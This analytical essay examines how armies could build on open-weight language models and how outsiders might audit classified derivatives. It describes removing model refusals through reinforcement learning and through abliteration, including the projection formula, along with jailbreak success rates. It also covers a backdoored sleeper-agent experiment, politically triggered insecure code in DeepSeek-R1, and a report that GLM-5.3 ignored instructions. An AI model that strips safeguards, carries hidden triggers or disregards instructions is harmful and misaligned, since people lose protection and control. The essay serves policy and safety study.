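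With only four successes in 100, luck could explain much of the difference from zero. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Both versions started from the same weights, about 700 billion of them according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the training done after a model has learned from general text. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai still called the new cyber abilities "emergent", which suggests that they appeared by themselves.

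An inspector who tested GLM-5.2 in July could have described it accurately but badly misjudged what Z.ai would make from the same underlying weights by August. An army might find it harder to make such a different model, because Z.ai had the original training setup and the engineers who built GLM-5.2, and may have started from an untuned version rather than the release.

### Refusals

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to stop refusing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader rewarded answers that complied with dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly 0% and that the copy kept its scores on a test of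 graduate-level science.

Another method, called abliteration, needs no training. An engineer runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and finds the pattern of internal activity that most clearly separates the two. If r is that pattern, written as a column of numbers of length 1, the engineer removes it from each matrix W that adds to the activity:

W' = W − r rᵀW

The model can then no longer produce the signal that normally leads to a refusal, but its other calculations stay much the same.

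With some models, a user can get past the safeguards without changing the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, compared with $4,400 in the experiment the House committees cited, and an army could easily afford either.

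Most armies would also have a practical reason to remove refusals, since a planning tool that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to them. An inspector should assume that the army has removed them, whatever the base model's refusal rate.

### Fine-tuning the base as an adversary would

The inspector can learn more by building a dangerous derivative and testing it. OpenAI did this with the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights, to help decide whether to release the original.

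Wallace and colleagues assumed the adversary was a skilled team with good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed that the team could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because a team that could would not need the release. They then took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss, removed its refusals, and trained it separately for biology and for hacking.

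For biology, OpenAI's researchers let gpt-oss use a web browser during training and gave it questions from public and internal collections. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published laboratory procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. They blocked websites with the solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

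The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of open-ended questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained copy still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The outside group SecureBio ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could also browse the web.

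The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The model mostly failed because it gave up too soon, wasted time on slow commands or used its tools badly, which had little to do with security knowledge. It had a browser but didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts.

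OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version had reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release.

OpenAI was judging its own product, which it wanted to release. Still, the study addressed a better question than a refusal test does, and the researchers described its weaknesses. The training sets were small and the tools were simple. The researchers didn't try training the model on large amounts of the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, though a comparison with another OpenAI model suggested that the filtering had made little difference. They also compared their retrained model with other open models that nobody had retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative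 to its rivals than it was.

Z.ai's later success is a reason to be cautious about the gpt-oss hacking result. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss, but it made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Z.ai had a newer and larger model and may have done far more training. If an inspector can add an ability to a base model, other people can too, but a team with more practice tasks might succeed even where the inspector fails.

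### Why the result is usually a lower bound

Write B for the base, m for a way of changing it and S for the score on some task. An inspector who tries several changes can report the best result:

L = max S(m(B)), over the changes tried

An army that can make all the same changes can reach at least L. It may do much better, partly because it can train on data an inspector won't have. A navy may have decades of labelled sonar recordings, and an intelligence service has reports that analysts later confirmed or corrected. Both are excellent training material for the tasks a military cares about.

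A state can also spend more on computing, both to train the model and to run it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would be reluctant to do so on a live system, where someone might notice.

The same weights can do more with better tools. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from removing refusals and adding a browser. A military builder could connect a model to maps, radio intercepts, a stock of working exploits or a team of other AI agents. An inspector can guess some of these connections but can't reproduce the databases behind them.

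Connecting the model to sensors and weapons makes the system differ even more from the published file. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines, according to AsiaOne. Such a system's performance depends on the cameras, the delay in the radio link and whether an officer can stop an attack, as well as on the model, so an inspector could know every weight without knowing how often the system would hit the wrong ship.

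L can be too high for a weak builder. A small army with one rented chip and a few engineers can't match OpenAI's training, so its derivative may fall well short of what OpenAI's researchers achieved. An inspector could repeat the exercise at several budgets, say $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and publish the best score at each. Readers could then use the score for the budget closest to that of the army they had in mind.

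The inspector would also have to choose different tasks. OpenAI measured help with biological weapons and hacking, but many military buyers want intelligence summaries, translations or lists of targets. Testing those well requires realistic cases with known answers, and many such cases are secret.

### Official tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several of the Chinese models that appear in the PLA's purchasing notices. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found that the company's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security, and warned about censorship, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital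 Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the recent evaluations. It placed the model on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

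CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, much as an army would, so any filters on Z.ai's online service did not affect the results. The copy stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which makes it a compressed derivative if models are identified strictly by file hash. CAISI reran two of Z.ai's published tests to check that compression had not noticeably weakened the model. Inspectors can use this method to apply a base model's results to a derivative, but only if they have both files.

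GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without a stated criminal purpose. A soldier could presumably phrase a request in the same neutral way. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

CAISI claims very little about derivatives. It notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the model's safeguards, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it measured only what someone could get by prompting. It didn't test any copy with the built-in refusals removed. CAISI therefore warns that worse versions are possible but didn't measure one, whereas OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

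Scores from different testers are also hard to combine. The scores below all come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI / CAISI | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts (12%) |

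The Z.ai figure comes from Baptista and Chen, and the Anthropic figure from Vonk. CAISI gives credit for each stage of an attack, such as crashing the program or reading its memory, and Z.ai presumably did the same, but Anthropic counted only finished exploits. The lower figure in the last row therefore does not mean that GLM-5.3 got worse. Someone who compared CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's 12% for GLM-5.3 might conclude that the newer model was weaker. An inspector who wants other people to compare a derivative with its base must also publish the scoring method.

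### Hidden faults in a foreign base

An army that builds a derivative has its own reason to examine the base model, which may have planted or accidental faults that appear only in circumstances ordinary tests don't cover.

The best-known evidence of such a fault is CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words and ran each version five times, for 30,250 tests in total, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. The added words described the customer, for example as a bank or an organisation run by Uyghurs, and were irrelevant to how the code should be written.

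Lawfare reports that R1 normally produced vulnerable code 19% of the time, fairly close to the 16% of a Western open model. A prompt that mentioned Tibet raised R1's rate to 27.2%, according to The Hacker News (2025). CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes one answer in which R1 wrote payment code with passwords in plain view and errors that would have stopped it from running, along with a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

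The 27.2% figure for Tibet is less certain than its precision implies. The researchers ran 50 tasks five times each for every combination of words, so 27.2% is 68 of 250 tests. At the normal rate of 19%, they would have expected 47 or 48. A count of 68 or more would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand. But they tested 121 combinations, so the chance that at least one would reach 68 is about one in nine, and higher if repeated runs of the same task tend to go wrong together. The finding is more convincing than this calculation alone implies because the insecure code was concentrated around Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects that Beijing censors.

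CrowdStrike, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, suggests that R1's political training may have taught it to associate these words with something negative, and that this association then affected unrelated work. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the fault.

CrowdStrike tested only the released model, so its study can't show whether a derivative would inherit the fault. Other experiments suggest that such behaviour can survive retraining. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so an accidental fault might be easier to remove.

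Perplexity, an American search company, provides a closer match to the military case because it retrained DeepSeek models to remove Chinese censorship. In 2025 Can Rager and colleagues searched one of these models, a descendant of DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight fine-tune of Llama, for topics it refused to discuss. The full-size model answered freely, but some refusals in line with Beijing's views returned in a compressed copy. An army could miss a fault in the same way if it retrained a base model, tested the result on a large server and then compressed it for use in a vehicle.

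Later tests of Chinese models have found different problems. The security company Irregular reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That would worry an army planning to let the model act on its own, but its engineers would have a good chance of noticing such behaviour in trials. They could much more easily miss a fault that appears only when a prompt mentions Tibet.

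GLM-5.2 did well on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents, on which DeepSeek's models had done badly in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none took control of the model. An automated search for new attacks did succeed, but it needed more attempts than with the other open models. A buyer who assumed that GLM-5.2 shared DeepSeek's weakness because both are Chinese would have been largely wrong.

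Much of a base model's training and behaviour carries over to an adapted model, but retraining can also remove a behaviour, hide it or leave it in place only for some prompts. The chairmen of the two House committees therefore claim more than this evidence supports when they write, in the report from the House Homeland Security Committee, that an adapted model carries "the original model's training and behavior".

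The builder can find out which of these has happened much more easily than an outside inspector. It can take the prompts its staff use, change one detail at a time, such as the name of a province or an enemy unit, and compare the answers of the base and the derivative. An outside inspector can look for faults in the base and publish the prompts that expose them, but no one knows whether the army's model has the same faults until someone runs those prompts on it.

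### What an audit of LLaMA would have revealed about ChatBIT

If an observer in 2024 had known for certain that ChatBIT's makers used the first LLaMA-13B, and had a perfect audit of that model, the most reliable conclusions would have been about the hardware. Like LLaMA-13B, ChatBIT would run on a single good graphics card, so an army could use it in a field headquarters with no outside connection. LLaMA-13B could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 English words. Unless its makers had extended that limit, which was possible by then, ChatBIT could not read a long intelligence report all at once.

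The audit would also have measured how well LLaMA summarised text and how often it invented facts about weapons and military units. The fine-tuning dialogues could teach the model a style of answer and some facts, but probably not enough to correct all its errors and fill all the gaps in its knowledge. An observer could reasonably have expected ChatBIT to keep inventing facts, but could not have predicted how often.

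LLaMA's weaknesses would have been a less reliable guide to a military derivative. Meta trained the model mostly on English, so the audit would have found that it handled Chinese poorly. Anyone who concluded from this that it was no use to Chinese analysts would have underestimated what further training could do. LLaMA's refusals would have been no guide, because Meta released the model without training it to refuse anything.

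If the audit had found a hidden fault in LLaMA, such as a phrase that made it drop part of a summary, ChatBIT might well have inherited the fault. ChatBIT's fine-tuning was tiny compared with LLaMA's original training, and its developers would have had no reason to include that phrase.

An inspector could have learned an unusual amount about ChatBIT by fine-tuning LLaMA as an adversary might. The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT had collected their dialogues online, so the inspector could have gathered similar ones and trained a rough copy for about $65 in computing, on the earlier assumptions. The copy would have given a fair idea of ChatBIT's quality. With OpenAI's budget of millions of dollars, the inspector might have built a much better model and so overestimated ChatBIT.

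Even the $65 copy would not have shown whether any PLA unit used ChatBIT or what its officers did with the answers. If the PLA later retrained ChatBIT on its own intelligence files, or let it search them, the copy would no longer be a good guide to ChatBIT's abilities.

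## Could a state let others check a classified derivative?

Only a test of the derivative can show for certain what it descends from or how it behaves, and no existing law requires an army to let outsiders test it. But engineers have found ways to test a secret model without showing it to the tester, and some of the underlying tools now work on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Military exclusions in AI law

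Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out these activities, so it covers both a contractor's fine-tune for an army and a ministry's own.

The exclusion ends when the use changes. If Poland's army made its own version of the national model PLLuM and the police later adopted it, the act would apply to the police. The exclusion also doesn't extend to the public base model, so Mistral has duties for a general-purpose model it publishes in Europe even if an army downloads it. European law therefore covers the published model, which anyone can already examine, but not the military's classified version.

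The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence under Article 3. The same article lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. An army's derivative would come under the defence exclusion, and a spy agency's probably under the national security one. The convention doesn't mention base models or what a model was derived from. The EU has a rule for modified models, the one-third test, but it doesn't cover an army's own system.

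### Weapons reviews, declarations and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

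Diplomats agreed the article in 1977, and it doesn't mention software or base models. A careful reviewer of a targeting system would still want to know which base model it was built on, because a hidden fault in that model could make the weapon strike the wrong people. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and many states have no regular review procedure. The article also probably doesn't cover a tool like ChatBIT, which was meant to help analysts read public material. The case for covering it would be stronger if its summaries were used directly to choose targets.

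Two voluntary declarations add a little, but neither gives outsiders a way to check a classified derivative. More than 50 states have endorsed an American-led declaration of 2023 on the military use of AI. Under it, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind its military AI, which could well include the base model. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

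The newest effort is at the United Nations, where states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the conference chair, Julien Thöni, said 128 states would start drafting an instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three can block a text.

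None of these three reports mentions base models or ancestry. The dispute was about human control over killing and whether the rules would be binding. An accord could in principle require states to examine the models inside the weapons it covers, but it would still not cover most of what the PLA seeks in its purchasing notices, such as translation and medical records.

### The check, step by step

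*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how one government could show another that it is following rules on AI without giving away its models. Checking a military derivative this way would take four steps.

The state begins by committing to one model. It joins the weights W to a long random number s and hands over the hash of the two together:

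h = SHA-256(W, s)

Without the secret value s, anyone could hash every published model, look for a match, and learn that an army runs an unmodified file. Adding s keeps the hash from revealing anything about the weights, and the state still can't swap in different weights later.

Next, the state loads its model into a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that encrypts its memory with keys the machine's operator doesn't have. The public base model is loaded too, and both sides can check it against its published hash.

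An agreed program then checks that W and s produce h and runs either a lineage test or a behaviour test, which prompts the derivative with questions. The program releases only a yes or a no.

A single yes or no reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty separate answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, so the two sides would need to limit the number of tests. A yes to "Does it descend from one of these 40 approved models?" also gives an enemy much less information than a yes to "Does it descend from Llama 2?", which identifies exactly which weights to practise attacks on.

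The lineage test would need less computing power than the behaviour test. The modelDNA tool reads only a small fraction of a model's weights, which even a small secure machine could manage, while a behaviour test has to run the whole model thousands of times.

The two sides would also argue over who may read the test beforehand. A state that knows how a lineage test works can try to train its model to evade it. If the tester keeps the test secret, the state has to worry that the test will extract more information than a yes or a no. For tests with hidden questions, Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could let the tester run the model but not read individual weights. That can work for a behaviour test but not for a lineage test, which has to read the weights.

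### Attestation in practice

Attestation lets the tester confirm which program ran. The chip hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a secret key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the agreed program.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working version for commercial models, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their secure machine starts from public software and creates a fresh encryption key. The model's owner checks the attestation, encrypts the model with that key and sends it in, and the auditor does the same with the test questions. The machine runs the test in a sealed-off area and produces one combined result. It also signs a statement tying the result to hashes of the model, test code and data, which goes into a public log.

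They tried it on a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The secure machine had no graphics chip and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. At the prices listed in the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the secure machine and $0.12 on the graphics chip, which is 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives the cost as only 21.7 times as much, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the secure features.

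Newer chips have removed almost all of that slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model with 229 billion weights, in secure mode on recent Nvidia chips. It lost about 1.5% of its speed on four chips and 3% on eight, although poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%. MiniMax is one of the developers named in the PLA's May 2026 notice, and the test shows that existing machines could hold a derivative of that size. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described secure mode as limited to a single chip. It described the technology as better suited to small, bounded checks than to whole training runs, and a test of one finished derivative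 is such a check.

Secure hardware could also record a derivative's ancestry when it is created. Before an audit, the Cambridge system can compress a model inside the secure machine and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original, identifying each by its hash. Schnabl and colleagues think the same step could cover fine-tuning. A state would load a public Llama, train it on secret data inside the machine and get a signed record of its descent, which would make a statistical lineage test unnecessary. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight chips in secure mode took about 10 to 13% longer. But a state has to plan for this from the start, so it doesn't work for models that armies already have.

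### Zero-knowledge proofs

A state could keep the derivative on its own machines and send out only a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed test gave the stated result. The recipient would learn nothing else about the weights and would not need to trust any chip.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for language models. The prover commits to the weights and rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. To avoid redoing the sums, the verifier sends a random number in each round of checking, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, therefore takes 30 rounds. A false total would pass only if the random numbers happened to hide the error, which is extremely unlikely. For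 steps that are not sums, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table.

Proof times have fallen quickly. One earlier system in the review took about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. A behaviour test with 1,000 such passes would take about 26 hours and cost $64. However, each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them entirely, which is harmless for a public Qwen model but unacceptable for a classified derivative.

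Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a proof system that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights on one chip, though by default each proof checks only one token of the answer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the cost of proving at 70 to 95 times the cost of running the model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

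| Source | What the system did | Model size (weights) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ran tests in secure hardware | 8 billion | About 48 times a graphics chip |
| Asad and Grunseid | Ran a model in secure hardware | 229 billion | 1.5 to 3% |
| Xia and colleagues | Reviewed proofs of fine-tuning steps | 3 to 13 billion | About 1,000 times |
| Solberg | Proved answers without hiding the weights | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times |
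| Pogorelec | Reported on proofs that hide the weights | 400 billion | 70 to 95 times |

An army could afford to prove how a model was fine-tuned, even at 1,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning itself. Based on the earlier estimate for fine-tuning ChatBIT, a proof that it came from LLaMA would cost about $65,000 and occupy a hundred chips for two weeks. Part of the work would be needed only once for each base model, because a commitment to released weights can serve every later audit, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out. An institute could therefore publish a commitment for each popular base model.

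The systems in the table prove answers or training steps, and none runs a lineage test. Thakur and Khoury's lineage score looks like a good candidate because it is mostly matrix multiplication, but someone would have to build the proof.

The proved model also isn't quite the one in use. Ordinary chips round numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so the provers substitute an exact whole-number version. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof is therefore about another derivative, unless the army also uses the whole-number version in service. A fault could appear in one version and not in the other, as with the compressed copy of Perplexity's model.

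### Who makes the chip and who guards it

Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make most of the secure hardware in these studies, are American companies. A Chinese official would have to assume that American intelligence might have a way into these companies' chips. American officials would have the same worry about Chinese intelligence and Huawei, which has also worked on secure chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this approach.

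Running the test on both countries' chips helps with one danger and worsens another. Suppose each chip has a 10% chance of a secret weakness, independently of the other, and the tester accepts a pass only if both chips report one. A cheat who wants to forge a pass needs both chips to be weak, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A spy who wants to steal the model needs only one weak chip, and the probability of that is

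1 − 0.9² = 0.19

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off in their own design.

Physical access is a more immediate worry. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to a machine extracted secrets by attaching a device to its memory. Guarded data centres resist such attacks better because outsiders can't reach the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers have lately favoured speed over resistance to physical attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of these technologies, says the technology's security depends on the hosting company not tampering with the machine.

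For a commercial customer, the host might be Amazon, which has little reason to attack its own machines. Between two governments, the host is likely to be one of the parties. Chinese engineers might extract the signing key from a machine in Beijing and forge a passing result, while American engineers might extract the model from a machine in Virginia. Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides could secure together, but nobody has built one for this purpose. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches a design for parties that don't trust each other and describes it as still at the planning stage.

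Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of this, since the state does the work on its own machines and the verifier relies on mathematics. The software could still contain errors. FlashProve's designers have a computer-checked proof that its method is sound, but they have tested the programs that carry it out without proving them correct.

### A different model in the field

A passing result applies only to the file that was tested, so an army could submit one model and use another. The Cambridge system deals with this by checking the model's hash each time someone loads it and signing each answer. A headquarters with secure servers could do the same. This makes less sense for a drone, because nobody outside the army would receive the signatures. If outsiders did receive them, they could see how often the army was using the system.

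Inspectors could instead check a random sample of the units in service. If 10% of the units carried an undeclared model and inspectors examined 22 of them, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

That calculation assumes the crew can't replace the model after hearing their unit has been picked. Replacing a file takes minutes, so inspectors would have to seal the equipment on the spot, which few armies would allow. The inspectors would also need to look for adapters in separate files.

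### Undeclared models

Every check so far requires the state to admit that the derivative exists. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared AI as a separate task and point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If, for example, tests of declared models catch 99% of violations but searches find only 5% of hidden models, a cheat will hide the model and face a 5% chance of detection.

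For the largest models, they suggest that inspectors locate the big data centres and check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done there. But their proposals concern thousands of advanced chips running for months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would use 1.44 million chip-hours, more than 40,000 times the 33 chip-hours estimated for ChatBIT. Baker and colleagues include limits on specialised military models among the rules that states might agree, but acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

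Their design also includes chips that run only what has been approved. Governments could require such locks on new chips, but older chips without them would remain, and a small derivative could run on those for years.

The remaining ways to check are informers, interviews and spying. These work best when a project involves many people, but ChatBIT's paper has only six authors. If public tenders like the PLA's could be used as evidence of a treaty violation, a state that meant to cheat would stop publishing them.

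### Warheads and submarine fuel

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a very similar problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector would measure the radiation, and a computer behind an "information barrier" would compare the readings with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector would see only a green or a red light. A Russian laboratory demonstrated a prototype in 2009, and Britain and Norway developed another, but no treaty has relied on one.

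The engineers faced the same conflict as the designers of secure AI hardware. The host had to be sure the device leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure the host hadn't rigged it. The engineers addressed this partly by using simple electronics that both sides could take apart. Checking an AI chip this way would hardly be possible, since Nvidia's B200, for example, has 208 billion transistors.

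A lineage test uses a reference that is easier to verify than the one in some warhead inspections. Those inspections compare the sealed object with a real warhead, and the inspector first has to be convinced that this warhead is genuine without looking inside it. The reference for a lineage test is a public model with a published hash. However, inspectors can count and tag warheads, which they can't do with copies of a file.

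The rules on submarine fuel, by contrast, keep inspectors out of the military activity. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons must put their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection, but the standard agreement lets them withdraw uranium to power submarines. The state must keep the agency informed of the quantity and promise not to use it in explosives, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency may not demand classified knowledge of the military activity. No country used this provision for decades, but Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since begun discussing arrangements with the agency.

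A similar rule for AI would require a state to declare only that it had taken a particular version of Qwen into classified use. Ordinary duties would resume if the state gave the derivative to its police or sold it abroad. Armies might well accept this rule because it reveals so little. But nobody would notice if a state copied Qwen without declaring it, whereas the IAEA knows how much uranium has left the civilian stock.

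### Whether states would agree

Allies have the best reasons to accept such checks. A NATO member that receives planning software from another may want to know whether it descends from a banned model, and the supplier would rather prove that it doesn't than hand over the weights. The test adds only a few percent to computing costs. Baker and colleagues cite a similar pilot, in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, to run confidential safety tests on secure hardware.

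Rivals have also accepted surprising intrusions when the danger was great enough. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues argue that a severe shared risk from AI, or a near miss, could produce similar cooperation. If so, that cooperation would probably start with a model connected to nuclear weapons rather than a translation tool.

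But an army usually gains little by proving anything about its derivative to an enemy. Learning the model's ancestor may help the enemy plan an attack, and even arranging the test confirms that the system exists. Honest states would give up some secrecy, yet a dishonest one could still keep a second, undeclared model. Arms control treaties at least gave each side a smaller enemy arsenal in return for lost secrecy, whereas passing a lineage test would show only that one declared file had an acceptable ancestor. The United States and Russia have just refused binding rules on autonomous weapons, and inspecting the software inside those weapons would go considerably further.

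Between rivals, the case against allowing such checks is more convincing at present, especially for small derivatives that are easy to hide. Rivals that fear the same accident could still get part of the benefit without inspection. A government that found a dangerous fault in a public base model could publish the prompts that expose it, and its rival could try them privately on its own derivatives. American officials did something comparable in the early 1960s, when they spoke publicly about the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, hoping Moscow would adopt the idea.
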